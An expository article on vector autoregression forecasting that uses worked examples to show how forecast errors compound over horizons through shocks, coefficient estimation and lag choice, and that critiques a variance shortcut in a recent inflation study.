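# Vector autoregression for multivariate forecasting, and how compounding errors limit its multi-step accuracy

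## How a vector autoregression forecasts several series at once

A vector autoregression, or VAR, is a statistical model that forecasts several related series together, such as inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate. Each series has its own equation, which predicts its value in the next period from the recent values of all the series. Economists took up the method in the 1980s, and small VARs later became a benchmark for judging newer forecasting systems, as Stock and Watson (2001) observed in *Vector Autoregressions*.

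A VAR forecasts only one period ahead. To reach a later date, the forecaster applies it repeatedly, each time treating the latest forecasts as if they were data. An error in one round can therefore carry into the next, and a forecast for two years out may contain errors accumulated over many rounds. How serious this problem is depends on the kind of error.

### From one series to several

The building block is the autoregression, a regression of one series on its own past. With a single lag (one past value) it reads:

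y(t+1) = c + a·y(t) + u(t+1)

Here c is a constant, a is the share of today's value that carries over to the next period, and u is the shock, the part of the next value that the true model cannot predict from the past. If y is the deviation from the series' long-run mean, the constant drops out. If a = 0.5 and the series is now 2 units above its mean, the forecast deviations for the next three periods are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. A shock fades in the same way, so a one-unit shock has an effect of aⁿ after n periods, as Whelan (2025) shows in the lecture notes *Vector Autoregressions*. An autoregression with p lags, or AR(p), has p coefficients like a, one for each lag.

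Other series may help forecast the one of interest, and the simplest way to use them is as predictors on the right-hand side of the equation. This lets them influence the forecast series but not the reverse. *Vector autoregressions*, in the OTexts forecasting textbook, gives an example where the influence ran both ways. In December 2008, the Australian government sent out cash payments in time for Christmas. The extra income raised spending, retailers reported strong sales, and the stronger economy then raised incomes. A model that only predicts spending from income leaves out the effect of spending on income.

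A VAR adds it by giving income an equation too. For two series and one lag, a VAR(1), the equations are:

y(t+1) = c₁ + a₁₁·y(t) + a₁₂·x(t) + u₁(t+1)

x(t+1) = c₂ + a₂₁·y(t) + a₂₂·x(t) + u₂(t+1)

The coefficient a₁₂ measures how much today's x matters for tomorrow's y, and a₂₁ measures the influence in the other direction. The running example is a made-up pair of series, both in deviations from their means:

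y(t+1) = 0.5·y(t) + 0.4·x(t) + shock to y

x(t+1) = 0.1·y(t) + 0.8·x(t) + shock to x

x is more persistent than y, and y tends to follow x but has only a weak effect on it.

The general model, VAR(p), has K series and p lags. Write Y(t) for the column of all K values at date t. Then:

Y(t+1) = c + A₁·Y(t) + A₂·Y(t−1) + … + Aₚ·Y(t−p+1) + u(t+1)

Each A is a K-by-K table of coefficients. The entry in row i, column j of A₂ is the weight that series i's equation gives to the second-latest value of series j. Economists call this version, with only past values on the right-hand side, the reduced form. Structural VARs add assumptions about how the series affect each other within the same period. Economists need these assumptions to estimate, for example, what a change in interest rates would cause, but not to forecast.

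Real coefficients are less tidy than invented ones. An online textbook on econometrics in the programming language R, in its chapter *Vector Autoregressions*, fits a VAR(2) to the growth of US gross domestic product (GDP) and the term spread, the gap between the interest rates on ten-year and three-month government debt. On quarterly data from 1981 to 2012 the growth equation comes out as:

growth(t) = 0.52 + 0.29·growth(t−1) + 0.22·growth(t−2) − 0.90·spread(t−1) + 1.33·spread(t−2)

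The two spread coefficients have opposite signs and nearly cancel, so either one alone would be misleading. A Granger causality test checks whether a series' lags, taken together, improve the prediction of the other series. Despite its name, the test concerns prediction, not cause. Here the lags of each series improve the prediction of the other, and the improvement is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in both cases.

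Stock and Watson describe the shocks as the "surprise" movements left over after accounting for past values. They average zero and show no pattern over time, but shocks to different series in the same period may move together. For example, news that raises unemployment in one quarter can also push down interest rates in that quarter. A table called the covariance matrix, usually written Σ, records these relationships. Its diagonal holds the variance of each series' shock, and its other entries measure how much each pair of shocks moves together. In the running example, both shocks have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so Σ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Correlated shocks would leave the point forecasts unchanged, because the best guess for every future shock is zero, but they would affect the likely size of the forecast errors.

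### Why Sims wanted every series inside the model

Christopher Sims proposed VARs in *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980) in reaction to the large economic models of the 1970s. The builders of those models chose which variables to leave out of each equation and treated many series as exogenous, meaning determined by forces outside the model. Sims thought economic theory seldom supported these decisions. In one of his examples, Americans who read about a frost in Brazil may stock up on coffee before the price rises. Brazilian weather then belongs in the equation for American demand, though a modeler might leave it out because it seems to affect only supply.

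Sims found the lists of exogenous variables no better. The model of the Federal Reserve Board and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had over 90, including farm prices and the volume of exports. He said the builders treated these as exogenous because explaining them would have led too far from their main interests. He called claims that the models had separated one economic relationship from another "incredible".

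Sims instead treated all the variables as endogenous, or determined inside the system, and estimated the coefficients from the data. Cooley and LeRoy, in *Atheoretical macroeconometrics*, state that prior knowledge then guides only the choice of series and the number of lags. Sims fitted such a system to quarterly data for the United States (1949–75) and West Germany (1958–76), with six series (money, real output, unemployment, wages, prices and import prices). Four lags of six series in six equations make 144 coefficients, not counting constants and trends. The number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of series, and Sims wrote that larger systems would need some further constraint.

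Sims objected to what the builders of large models claimed to know about the economy; he was not arguing that VARs forecast better. He granted that the large models were useful for forecasting, and even that false restrictions can improve a forecast when a model has a great many coefficients. He judged his own system well behaved over any reasonable forecasting horizon, but called its behaviour in the very long run "nonsensical". American money, wages and prices moved together for about the first 40 quarters of a projection, as one would expect, but after that their cycles slipped out of phase.

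### Estimating the coefficients and choosing the lags

Ordinary least squares estimates each equation separately by finding the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared residuals (the gaps between actual and fitted values). In the running example, this means regressing y(t+1) on y(t) and x(t), and x(t+1) on the same two variables. Because every equation has the same variables on the right-hand side, estimating them jointly would give the same coefficients, even when the shocks are correlated.

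The number of lags is a harder choice. Di Persio (2015), in *Autoregressive approaches to import–export time series I*, reports rules of thumb based on the calendar: at least 12 lags for monthly data and usually six for quarterly data. The formal method is an information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and charges for every coefficient. The Bayes information criterion (BIC) for a VAR with p lags is:

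BIC(p) = ln det Σ̂(p) + K(Kp + 1)·ln(T)/T

T is the number of observations, and Σ̂(p) is the covariance matrix of the residuals. Its determinant, det, reduces that matrix to one number that shrinks as the fit improves. The forecaster computes the score for each candidate p and chooses the p with the lowest score. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) has the same form with 2 in place of ln(T), so it penalizes extra lags less in any sample of eight or more observations.

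AIC penalizes extra lags less than BIC does. With two series and 128 quarters, as in the GDP example, one more lag adds four coefficients. Adding that lag lowers BIC only if the determinant of the residual covariance matrix falls by more than about 14 per cent, whereas a fall of about 6 per cent is enough to lower AIC.

The two criteria can therefore favor very different numbers of lags for the same data. OTexts fits VARs to quarterly changes in US consumption and income. BIC is lower for one lag than for five (869 against 883), while AICc, a version of AIC corrected for small samples, is lower for five lags than for one (806 against 837). The one-lag model's residuals still show a pattern over time in the consumption equation, so the model has missed something predictable. OTexts nonetheless advises care with AICc because it tends to select many lags, and often prefers BIC for VARs.

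Di Persio notes that in large samples BIC finds the true number of lags, if there is one, while AIC may choose too many. BIC's advantage matters less if the true process has no finite number of lags, which is more believable for an economy. Ivanov and Kilian (2001), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Lag-Order Selection for Vector Autoregressions*, found AIC the most accurate choice for monthly VARs, but they measured the accuracy of estimates of how shocks spread through the system, so their ranking may not hold for forecasts.

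Both criteria are also poorly matched to forecasts a year or two out, because in their usual form they measure how well the model fits one period ahead. A model can be nearly right at one step and still leave out a slow movement that matters at twelve. *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs* (2025) instead estimates the expected loss at the horizon of interest and uses that estimate to choose the number of lags. It also uses the estimate to set the amount of shrinkage (how strongly coefficients are pulled towards simple values) and to choose between ways of making the multi-step forecast.

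### Trends and stability

Many economic series, such as the level of GDP, have no fixed mean. The simplest example is the random walk, in which next period's value is today's value plus a shock, so every shock has a permanent effect. Least squares can give badly misleading results on such data, and often finds a relationship between two unrelated random walks. The usual remedy is to difference the data and model the change from one period to the next. For GDP, economists take the logarithm first, so that the change is a growth rate.

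Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, difference each series once or twice as needed, forecast the differences, and add up the forecasts to get back to the level. Because the forecasts are added up, a growth forecast that is too high in the first month leaves the level forecast too high a year later, even if growth matches the forecast in every later month. Marcellino and colleagues report that practitioners disagree on whether prices, wages and money should be differenced once or twice.

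Differencing can also throw away information. Some series, called cointegrated, wander individually but stay close to one another, such as two interest rates whose gap always narrows again. Today's gap helps predict the coming changes, but a VAR in differences does not include it. Whelan calls such a model misspecified and recommends a vector error correction model, which is a VAR in differences with the gap added back. Lütkepohl (2011), in *Vector autoregressive models*, notes that a VAR fitted to the undifferenced levels also works, even when one does not know which gaps tend to close.

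Once the series are in a suitable form, a VAR should be stable, meaning that without new shocks the series return to their means. For a single series with one lag, this requires a coefficient between −1 and 1. For several series, stability depends on all the coefficients together. Suppose each of two series depends on its own last value with weight 0.5 and on the other's with weight 0.6. Every coefficient is well below 1, but if both series start at 1, they reach 1.1 after one period and 1.21 after two, and they keep growing without limit.

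The right test of whether the series die out uses the eigenvalues of the coefficient matrix. A number λ is an eigenvalue if some mixture of the series is multiplied by λ each period. The running example has two eigenvalues, 0.9 and 0.4. If y and x start out equal, for example at 1, both are 0.9 times as large in the next period. If they start at 4 and −1, the next values are 1.6 and −0.4, which are 0.4 times the starting values. Any other starting point is a blend of these two shrinking patterns, so both series decay toward zero. The slower pattern takes between six and seven periods to halve.

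With more than one lag there are several coefficient matrices, and it is not obvious whose eigenvalues to take. The solution is a piece of bookkeeping called the companion form. Stack this period's values on top of last period's, and call the taller column Z. For two lags:

Z(t) = Y(t) on top of Y(t−1)

Z(t+1) = F·Z(t) + shocks

The top rows of the matrix F contain A₁ and A₂ side by side. The bottom rows contain only ones and zeros, which copy Y(t) into the place where the older values belong. Any VAR(p) can be rewritten this way as a VAR(1) with K times p entries, so results for one lag also apply to it. The VAR is stable if all eigenvalues of F lie inside the unit circle, meaning their absolute values are below 1. Eigenvalues can be complex, in which case the series swing up and down as they settle, like Sims's slowly fading cycles. Di Persio's version of the condition requires roots outside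 the unit circle, which is equivalent because those roots are the reciprocals of the eigenvalues.

### Iterating the example by hand

Suppose the latest observation is y = 1 and x = 2. The horizon, h, is the number of periods between that observation and the date of the forecast. Setting all future shocks to zero gives:

| Horizon | Forecast of y | Forecast of x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.3 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.7 |
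| 2 | 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.4 × 1.7 = 1.33 | 0.1 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.7 = 1.49 |
| 3 | 0.5 × 1.33 + 0.4 × 1.49 = 1.261 | 0.1 × 1.33 + 0.8 × 1.49 = 1.325 |

The second forecast of y uses 1.7, the first forecast of x. A forecaster who cared only about y would still have to forecast x, because nobody has observed next period's x yet. Leaving x at its last known value of 2 would have given 1.45 for y instead of 1.33. With K series, the forecaster has to predict all K at every date before the target date.

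A one-lag autoregression with a coefficient between 0 and 1 also could not produce this path for y, because it can only predict a steady return to the mean. Here the forecast for y moves further from the mean for two periods, because x is high and raises it, before it falls. By the tenth period both forecasts are 0.63, and after that they decline together by 10 percent each period, which is the slow pattern with eigenvalue 0.9.

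These are iterated forecasts, made by applying a one-step model h times. A model with more lags continues to use actual observations as inputs for slightly longer. The two-step forecast from a VAR(4) uses one forecast and three actual values of each series, and forecasts from the fifth step on use only earlier forecasts.

Working through the steps suggests that something uncertain is piling up, but the arithmetic is tamer than that. Substituting the first step into the second gives the two-step forecast of y directly in terms of today's data:

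forecast of y(t+2) = 0.29·y(t) + 0.52·x(t)

With y = 1 and x = 2 this is again 1.33, and the expression no longer contains the intermediate forecasts. Applying the model h times multiplies today's values by the h-th power of the coefficient matrix. If the coefficients are correct, the result is the best forecast that today's values allow, so any harm from feeding forecasts back in must come from what the forecaster does not know.

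### Other routes to the same date, and how to compare them

The weights 0.29 and 0.52 can also be estimated by regressing y two periods ahead on today's y and x, instead of estimating a one-step model and iterating it. This is called a direct forecast, and it requires a separate regression for every horizon. With unlimited data from the running example, the direct regression would give the same weights, but in a sample of ordinary size the two methods give different answers. According to Marcellino and colleagues, iterating uses the data more efficiently if the one-step model is right, but the direct regression is less affected if that model is wrong.

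The R chapter *Vector Autoregressions* uses data up to the end of 2012 to make iterated and direct forecasts for the second quarter of 2013. The iterated forecasts are 1.69 per cent for GDP growth and 1.88 points for the term spread, while the printed direct forecasts are 2.44 per cent and 1.67 points. Part of the gap between the growth forecasts may come from a coding error. The code for the direct forecasts supplies the last two quarters in the wrong order, so it applies the weight meant for the newest figure to the older one.

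A direct forecast of y needs no forecast of x, and hence no equation for x. It is one kind of single-target equation, which forecasts one series from its own past and from indicators, series that help with the prediction but that the equation does not itself forecast. Such an equation suits someone who wants to know only next year's inflation. As Stock and Watson remark, a single equation can also be regarded as one line of a larger VAR. In the running example, the first line gives a one-step forecast of 1.3 for y with or without the second line. The two approaches differ at the second step, where a forecaster with only the line for y must find a value for x elsewhere or switch to a direct regression.

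Forecasting methods are usually compared by their mean squared forecast error (MSFE), the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome. Errors of 1, −2 and 0.5 give an MSFE of (1 + 4 + 0.25)/3 = 1.75, and the error of −2 accounts for more than three quarters of it. Some researchers report the square root, which is in the same units as the series. Direct and iterated forecasts can be compared by their relative MSFE, which is the direct forecast's MSFE divided by the iterated forecast's. A value above 1 means that the iterated forecast was more accurate.

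The score means little if the model was estimated on the same outcomes it is forecasting. A model with enough lags will fit the past closely but may still forecast badly, so researchers run a pseudo-out-of-sample test, in which they pick an earlier date and forecast using only the data up to then. Marcellino and colleagues, for example, forecast each month of 1985 from models that they had selected and estimated on data up to December 1984. They then moved forward a month, chose the lags and estimated the coefficients again, and made new forecasts, repeating this through to 2002. The test is called "pseudo" because it only approximates forecasting in real time. Stock and Watson, for instance, note that they used revised data, which differed slightly from the figures a forecaster would have had on the day.

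### Three ways to be wrong

Suppose the forecast for three periods ahead was y = 1.261 and y turned out to be 0.4. The error may have come from new shocks to either series during those three periods, which no forecaster could have known in advance. The coefficients may also have been wrong, since a real forecaster would not know that x carries over with a weight of 0.8 and might have estimated 0.86 from a short sample. Or the model itself may have been wrong, because it omitted a third series that mattered or because it had only one lag when x took two periods to affect y.

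Di Persio's account of forecast error covers future shocks and estimated coefficients, which is complete if the model is right. Lütkepohl (2005), in *Stable Vector Autoregressive Processes*, begins with a model whose coefficients are known exactly. He concedes that this is unrealistic, but it lets him explain the effect of the shocks before dealing with estimation and model choice. Separating these sources of error matters in practice because their remedies differ. A longer run of data reduces the error from estimated coefficients, but not the error from future shocks or a wrong model.

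## Algebra: how errors grow when the model is exactly right

Suppose the running example describes the two series exactly and the forecaster knows every coefficient. Only future shocks can then cause errors, but the errors can still be large. The forecast of y for three periods ahead was 1.261, so an outcome of 0.4 would miss it by about 0.86. That miss would not be evidence against the model, because shocks alone give the errors at that horizon a standard deviation of 1.33.

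### How a shock becomes a forecast error

One period ahead, the error is the shock itself, because the forecaster gets everything else right. Two periods ahead, the outcome is A·Y(t+1) plus a new shock, while the forecast is A times the forecast of Y(t+1). Write e(h) for the column of errors, outcome minus forecast, at horizon h. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome leaves:

e(2) = u(t+2) + A·e(1) = u(t+2) + A·u(t+1)

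Repeating the step gives the error at any horizon:

e(h) = u(t+h) + A·u(t+h−1) + A²·u(t+h−2) + … + Aʰ⁻¹·u(t+1)

The forecast error includes the latest shock in full and weights each earlier shock according to how long ago it occurred.

Suppose, for example, that x comes out at 2.2 next period instead of the forecast 1.7, and that every other shock is zero. The forecast of y for that period is still correct, since x affects y only with a delay. One period later, the extra 0.5 in x adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 to y, and x is still 0.40 above its forecast. The error in y the period after that is therefore 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.26. It peaks at 0.27 one period later and then fades to 0.25, 0.23 and eventually 0.14 ten periods after the original miss.

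Wrongly changing the first forecast of x by 0.5 would cause errors of the same size in y. In either case, the errors build up over the steps of a single forecast. A forecaster who makes a new forecast one period later starts from the actual value of x, so the earlier error does not affect it.

With more than one lag, the weight on a shock i periods before the target date is the top-left K-by-K block of Fⁱ, where F is the companion matrix. This block is usually written Φ(i), and with one lag it equals Aⁱ. Lütkepohl works through a made-up VAR(2) for inflation and an interest rate, in which the interest rate responds to inflation one period earlier with a weight of 0.4 and two periods earlier with a weight of 0.25. A one-point inflation shock raises the interest rate by 0.4 points after one period, 0.65 after two and 0.57 after three. The second lag makes the effect build up for longer.

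The weights arise because the series themselves carry shocks forward, so a direct forecast with the right coefficients would make the same errors. The iterated forecast is the best possible only if the shocks are independent over time. If they are merely uncorrelated, it is the best linear forecast, as Lütkepohl notes, but a nonlinear method might beat it.

### How much of the error comes from the other series

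The covariance matrix of the errors, V(h), is a running sum:

V(h) = Σ + Φ(1)·Σ·Φ(1)′ + Φ(2)·Σ·Φ(2)′ + … + Φ(h−1)·Σ·Φ(h−1)′

The mark ′ means that a matrix's rows and columns are swapped. Each extra period adds a term that cannot reduce any variance, so the expected squared error never falls as the horizon lengthens.

In the running example the shocks are uncorrelated and have variance 1, which makes the sum easy to do by hand. The error variance of y is the sum of the squared weights on all the shocks. At two periods it is 1² + 0.5² + 0.4² = 1.41, where the last term is the contribution of x. Splitting the total in this way at every horizon gives what economists call the forecast error variance decomposition:

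| Horizon | Error variance of y | From shocks to y | From shocks to x | Share from x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 0.16 | 11% |
| 3 | 1.76 | 1.33 | 0.43 | 24% |
| 4 | 2.09 | 1.37 | 0.71 | 34% |
| 10 | 3.17 | 1.45 | 1.72 | 54% |
| Limit | 3.60 | 1.47 | 2.13 | 59% |

Shocks to y make most of their contribution to y's forecast error variance by the second period. About four fifths of the total rise in that variance, from 1 to 3.60, comes from x. Errors compound across variables here because shocks to x last, which makes x hard to forecast far ahead, and y depends on x. The effect in the other direction is small, with shocks to y accounting for only about 3 per cent of the long-run error variance of x.

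In this example, shocks to x affect y whether or not the forecaster models x, so the example does not show that including x makes the forecasts of y worse.

The share of a series' forecast error variance that comes from another series need not rise steadily with the horizon. SAS's *Forecasting*, a page in the manual for its VAR software, gives a two-variable example in which shocks to the first series account for 9 per cent of the second's error variance one period ahead. That share rises to 56 per cent at four periods, then falls to 54 per cent at five, while the error variance rises throughout, from 1.42 to 5.07.

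That 9 per cent at the first step also shows a difficulty with the method. A series can affect another within the same period only if their shocks are correlated, and the analyst must then decide which series to attribute the common part to. The usual procedure puts the series in an order and attributes the common part to whichever comes first. In Lütkepohl's invented system of investment, income and consumption growth, income comes before consumption, and 34 per cent of consumption's one-step error variance is attributed to income. If consumption came first, none of it would be.

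The data cannot determine the order of the variables. Lütkepohl reports Sims's advice to try several orders and see whether the conclusions change. The order matters for attributing forecast errors to particular series, but it does not affect the forecasts or the total error variance, so a forecaster who only wants to know how large the errors will be can ignore it.

### When the errors stop growing

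In a stable system the weights shrink towards zero, and the error variance levels off at the variance of the series itself, which is 3.60 for y. At long horizons the forecast approaches the mean, so its expected squared error approaches that of always predicting the mean. A correct, stable VAR never has a higher expected squared error than that at any horizon.

The forecasts lose their value quickly as the horizon grows. One period ahead, the VAR's error variance is 72 per cent below the ceiling, which is the error variance of a forecast using only the mean. The reduction falls to 42 per cent at four periods, 12 per cent at ten and between 1 and 2 per cent at twenty.

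The speed of this decline depends mainly on the largest eigenvalue, which is 0.9 in the running example. In Lütkepohl's three-variable system it is 0.5, and the error variance of investment growth is 2.25, 2.81 and 2.95 in the first three periods, against a ceiling of 3.00. The variance hardly grows after the second period because it is already close to that ceiling. In the extreme case where y depends only on last period's x, and x is pure noise, the error variance of y rises once, between the first and second periods, and then stays constant.

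Two-period errors that are much larger than one-period errors may therefore show that the one-period forecast was good; they are not evidence that the model is breaking down. Pure noise has the same forecast error variance at every horizon because no model can predict it.

Without stability, the forecast error variance has no upper bound. A random walk, whose shocks are permanent, has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, known as a unit root. If its shocks have variance 1, its forecast error variance equals the horizon. *A Companion to Theoretical Econometrics* likewise describes the forecast error variance as generally unbounded for series with unit roots, and as bounded by the series' own variance for stationary series.

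Eigenvalues above 1 are worse. The earlier pair of series with weights of 0.5 on their own past and 0.6 on each other's has an eigenvalue of 1.1. If its shocks are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the error variances compare as follows:

| Horizon | y in the running example | Random walk | Series in the explosive pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 2.09 | 4 | 3.23 |
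| 10 | 3.17 | 10 | 14.1 |
| 20 | 3.55 | 20 | 105.9 |
| 40 | 3.60 | 40 | 4,875 |

Only the last column fits the common idea that errors feed on themselves and multiply. At four periods, its errors are still smaller than the random walk's, so a short test would not reveal the danger at longer horizons. The standard deviation of the random walk's error grows only with the square root of the horizon, so the horizon must quadruple for the error to double.

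Even in a system with unit roots, the forecast error variance of some quantities can stay bounded, such as that of the gap between two cointegrated series. For example, a short-term interest rate might follow a random walk while a long-term rate closes half the gap between them each period, with independent shocks of variance 1 to each. Twenty periods ahead, the error variance is 20 for the short rate and 18.7 for the long rate, but it levels off at 2.67 for the gap.

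Lütkepohl gives the general result for systems whose series need differencing at most once. If K series have r independent stationary combinations, K − r random walks drive the system. A forecaster may then have a useful idea of how far apart interest rates will be in five years while knowing very little about their levels.

### Why errors at neighboring horizons go together

The two-period error includes the one-period shock, carried forward, so forecasts that start from the same data have correlated errors at successive dates. For y in the running example, the correlation is 0.42 between the errors for the first and second periods and 0.77 between those for the tenth and eleventh. If the forecast for one distant date turns out too low, the forecast for the next date probably will too.

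A chart of forecasts may show a 95 per cent range around each one. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, each range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way and has a 95 per cent chance of containing the outcome for its own date. The chance that all twelve monthly outcomes in a year fall inside their ranges is lower. Lütkepohl's remedy divides the permitted 5 per cent risk among the dates, which for twelve months widens each range to about 2.87 standard deviations either way. These ranges are wider than necessary because the method does not account for the tendency of misses to occur together.

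The correlation matters more when the forecaster adds forecasts up. If y is a growth rate, its sum over two periods is the total growth. The error in that sum is:

1.5·(first shock to y) + 0.4·(first shock to x) + (second shock to y)

The first shock to y has a weight of 1.5 in the two-period total because it raises growth by its full amount in the first period and by half as much in the second. The error variance of the total is 1.5² + 0.4² + 1 = 3.41. Adding the separate variances for the two periods gives only 1 + 1.41 = 2.41. The difference of 1 is twice the covariance between the two errors.

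Forecasters often need to predict a sum. *Multistep Predictions from Multivariate ARMA-GARCH Models and their Value for Portfolio Management* (Hlouskova, Schmidheiny and Wagner, 2002) considers an investor who has, for example, daily data but adjusts a portfolio less often. The investor needs the covariance matrix of the total returns up to the next adjustment, and the paper derives formulas for it. The same problem arises when economists forecast changes in a series and add them up to get its level, as Marcellino and colleagues did.

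The error variance of y levels off at 3.60, but the error variance of its running total grows without limit, and in the long run each extra period adds about 56 to it. A forecaster with a stable model of growth, whose errors are bounded, can therefore still face unbounded errors when forecasting the level.

### A shortcut in a recent inflation study

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, leave out the covariances. They forecast inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland up to twelve months ahead, and ask whether the models' estimates of their own uncertainty are accurate. The models include Bayesian VARs, which combine the data with prior beliefs about the coefficients. These VARs forecast monthly changes in the inflation rate, and the inflation forecast is the latest rate plus those changes.

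To estimate the uncertainty, Grob and colleagues add up the variances of the separate steps "under the standard assumption that forecast errors at each step are independent". This assumption is correct for the shocks and for one-step forecasts made in successive months with a true model. But the steps of an iterated forecast all start from the same month and share shocks, so their errors are independent only if the changes can't be predicted from the past.

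The appendix contains another simplification. At each step the calculation uses a one-step variance, although the error variance of a forecast change normally rises with the horizon. If y in the running example were the monthly change in inflation, the two simplifications would have these effects on the error variance of the inflation forecast:

| Months ahead | Correct variance | Adding the correct variance of each step | Adding one-step variances |
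|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.41 | 2.41 | 2 |
| 4 | 13.5 | 6.26 | 4 |
| 12 | 156 | 29.7 | 12 |

At twelve months, a range meant to contain 95 per cent of outcomes would contain about 61 per cent if the forecaster ignored only the covariances, and about 41 per cent with both simplifications. The point forecasts would not change.

The running example makes the problem look severe because x is so persistent. With real data, the size and direction of the error depend on how one month's change in inflation relates to the next. The shortcut makes the ranges too narrow if a rise in one month tends to be followed by another, but it can make them too wide if rises tend to reverse. For example, when half of each month's change reverses in the next, the correct two-month variance is 1.25, while adding the separate variances gives 2.25.

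Grob and colleagues found that the Bayesian VARs' forecast ranges were too narrow, and in the American data the problem grew worse at longer horizons. In the euro area, between 9 and 10 per cent of outcomes at twelve months fell at the extreme edge of the forecast distribution, where the models had assigned almost no probability. Grob and colleagues do not attribute the narrow ranges to the variance calculation, but the shortcut would produce them if changes in inflation persist.

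Accumulating errors cannot fully explain the overconfidence. The American forecasts were already overconfident at one month, before errors could accumulate, and their worst failures came during the financial crisis of 2008–09 and the inflation surge of 2021–22. The Swiss three-month forecasts showed no sign of overconfidence.

Still, the comparison with simpler models is not quite fair. The benchmark that predicts no change in inflation was often better calibrated, but Grob and colleagues set its range from its own past errors at each horizon, and those errors already include any shocks that the steps share. They did not set the VARs' ranges this way, so we cannot tell from the study how much of the VARs' overconfidence comes from the models and how much from the variance calculation.

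Forecasters can avoid the shortcut with little extra work. For a VAR fitted to differenced data, SAS calculates the error covariances of the original series from the accumulated weights on each shock, as in the two-period sum above. Simulating many future paths from the model and summing the changes along each one would also keep the covariances.

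## Algebra: what estimating the coefficients adds

With 100 observations from the running example, the estimated weight of x on its own past has a standard error of about 0.07, so an estimate of 0.86 instead of the true 0.8 would not be unusual. If every other coefficient is right and the latest values are again y = 1 and x = 2, the forecast of y is correct for the next period but 0.05 too high at two periods, 0.11 at three, 0.35 at ten and 0.36 at twenty. The error then shrinks to 0.18 at forty.

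A shock enters the forecast error once, but a wrong coefficient adds a new error each time the forecaster applies the model. These added errors eventually fade because the forecasts return to the mean, so the wrong coefficient multiplies smaller and smaller deviations from it.

### Counting the coefficients

A VAR with K series, p lags and a constant in each equation has K(Kp + 1) coefficients. With seven series and four lags, that is 203 coefficients, or 29 per equation. Thirty years of quarterly data on those series contain 840 data points, about four per coefficient. With twenty series and twelve lags, there are 4,820 coefficients, or 241 per equation, and forty years of monthly data provide about two data points for each. Clark and McCracken (2013), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, cite this shortage of data as a main reason forecasters often prefer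 shrinkage to least squares.

Lütkepohl derives a large-sample approximation for the cost. With estimated coefficients, the covariance matrix of the forecast errors is roughly:

V(h) + Ω(h)/T

V(h) is the part due to future shocks, Ω(h)/T is the part due to estimation, and T is the number of observations. The two parts add up because future shocks are unrelated to estimates made from past data. One period ahead, Ω(1) = (Kp + 1)·Σ, so each coefficient in an equation raises that equation's MSFE by 1/T of the shock variance, even if the coefficient belongs to a lag whose true weight is zero. For seven series, four lags and 120 quarters, the total increase is 29/120 of the shock variance, or about 24 per cent.

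If the series is hard to predict, estimating the coefficients can add more error than the lags remove. One period ahead, the estimated seven-series VAR does worse on average than a forecast that always equals the mean, unless the lags explain at least about a fifth of the variance of the series.

The approximation also understates the increase for large models. An exact formula exists for ordinary regressions with normally distributed predictors, which a VAR only resembles. For the seven-series case, this formula gives an increase of 32 per cent instead of 24. For twenty series, twelve lags and 480 months, it gives 101 per cent, compared with 50 per cent from the approximation.

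### One series and one coefficient

The effect of the horizon is easiest to see in a single series with one lag and a mean known to be zero. The h-step forecast is today's value multiplied by the h-th power of the estimated coefficient. If the estimate differs from the true coefficient a by a small amount d, its h-th power differs from aʰ by about h·aʰ⁻¹·d, because h·aʰ⁻¹ is the derivative of aʰ.

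In large samples d has variance (1 − a²)/T, and the average of y² is σ²/(1 − a²), where σ² is the variance of the shocks. Multiplying these together, the factor 1 − a² cancels, and estimation adds this much to the MSFE:

(h·aʰ⁻¹)²·σ²/T

The factor h makes the error grow with each repetition, while aʰ⁻¹ makes it shrink as the forecast approaches the mean. For a = 0.9, the added error in units of σ²/T is 1 at one period, 10.8 at five, 15.0 at ten and 7.3 at twenty. It is largest at nine and ten periods. For a = 0.5, the added error is the same at one and two periods and falls after that.

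Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, derive the general version, which also holds approximately for nonlinear models. The estimation error of an iterated forecast is the one-step estimation error times a factor that depends on the derivatives of the repeated model. They call this factor an amplification, but it can be less than 1. In the one-series case it is (h·aʰ⁻¹)², which for a = 0.5 is 0.56 three periods ahead. Their simulations of two-lag autoregressions matched the formula almost perfectly when the data contained very little measurement error. The match worsened as measurement error grew, because it biased the least-squares coefficients.

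Most forecasters also have to estimate the mean, and the error in that estimate does not die away as the horizon grows, because a long-horizon forecast approaches the estimated mean. The formulas in Chevillon and Hendry (2004), *Non-Parametric Direct Multi-step Estimation for Forecasting Economic Processes*, imply that this error raises an iterated forecast's MSFE by a further ((1 − aʰ)/(1 − a))²·σ²/T. For a = 0.9, the multiple of σ²/T grows from 1 at one period to 42 at ten and 77 at twenty, with a limit of 100. At long horizons, estimating the mean of a persistent series therefore adds more error than estimating its persistence.

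### Several series

For a VAR, Lütkepohl's formula is the sum, over all i and j from 0 to h − 1, of:

tr[(B′)ʰ⁻¹⁻ⁱ·Γ⁻¹·Bʰ⁻¹⁻ʲ·Γ] · Φ(i)·Σ·Φ(j)′

B is the companion matrix with an extra row and column for the constant. Γ holds the average products of the predictors (the constant and the lagged values) with one another, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The pieces correspond to those of the one-series case:

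- Γ⁻¹ and Σ, divided by T, give the sampling variance of the coefficients. Estimates are more precise when the predictors vary a lot and the shocks are small.
- The powers of B carry today's data forward to the round in which the coefficient error does its damage, and Γ measures how large those data typically are.
- Φ(i) carries the resulting mistake through the i rounds that remain.

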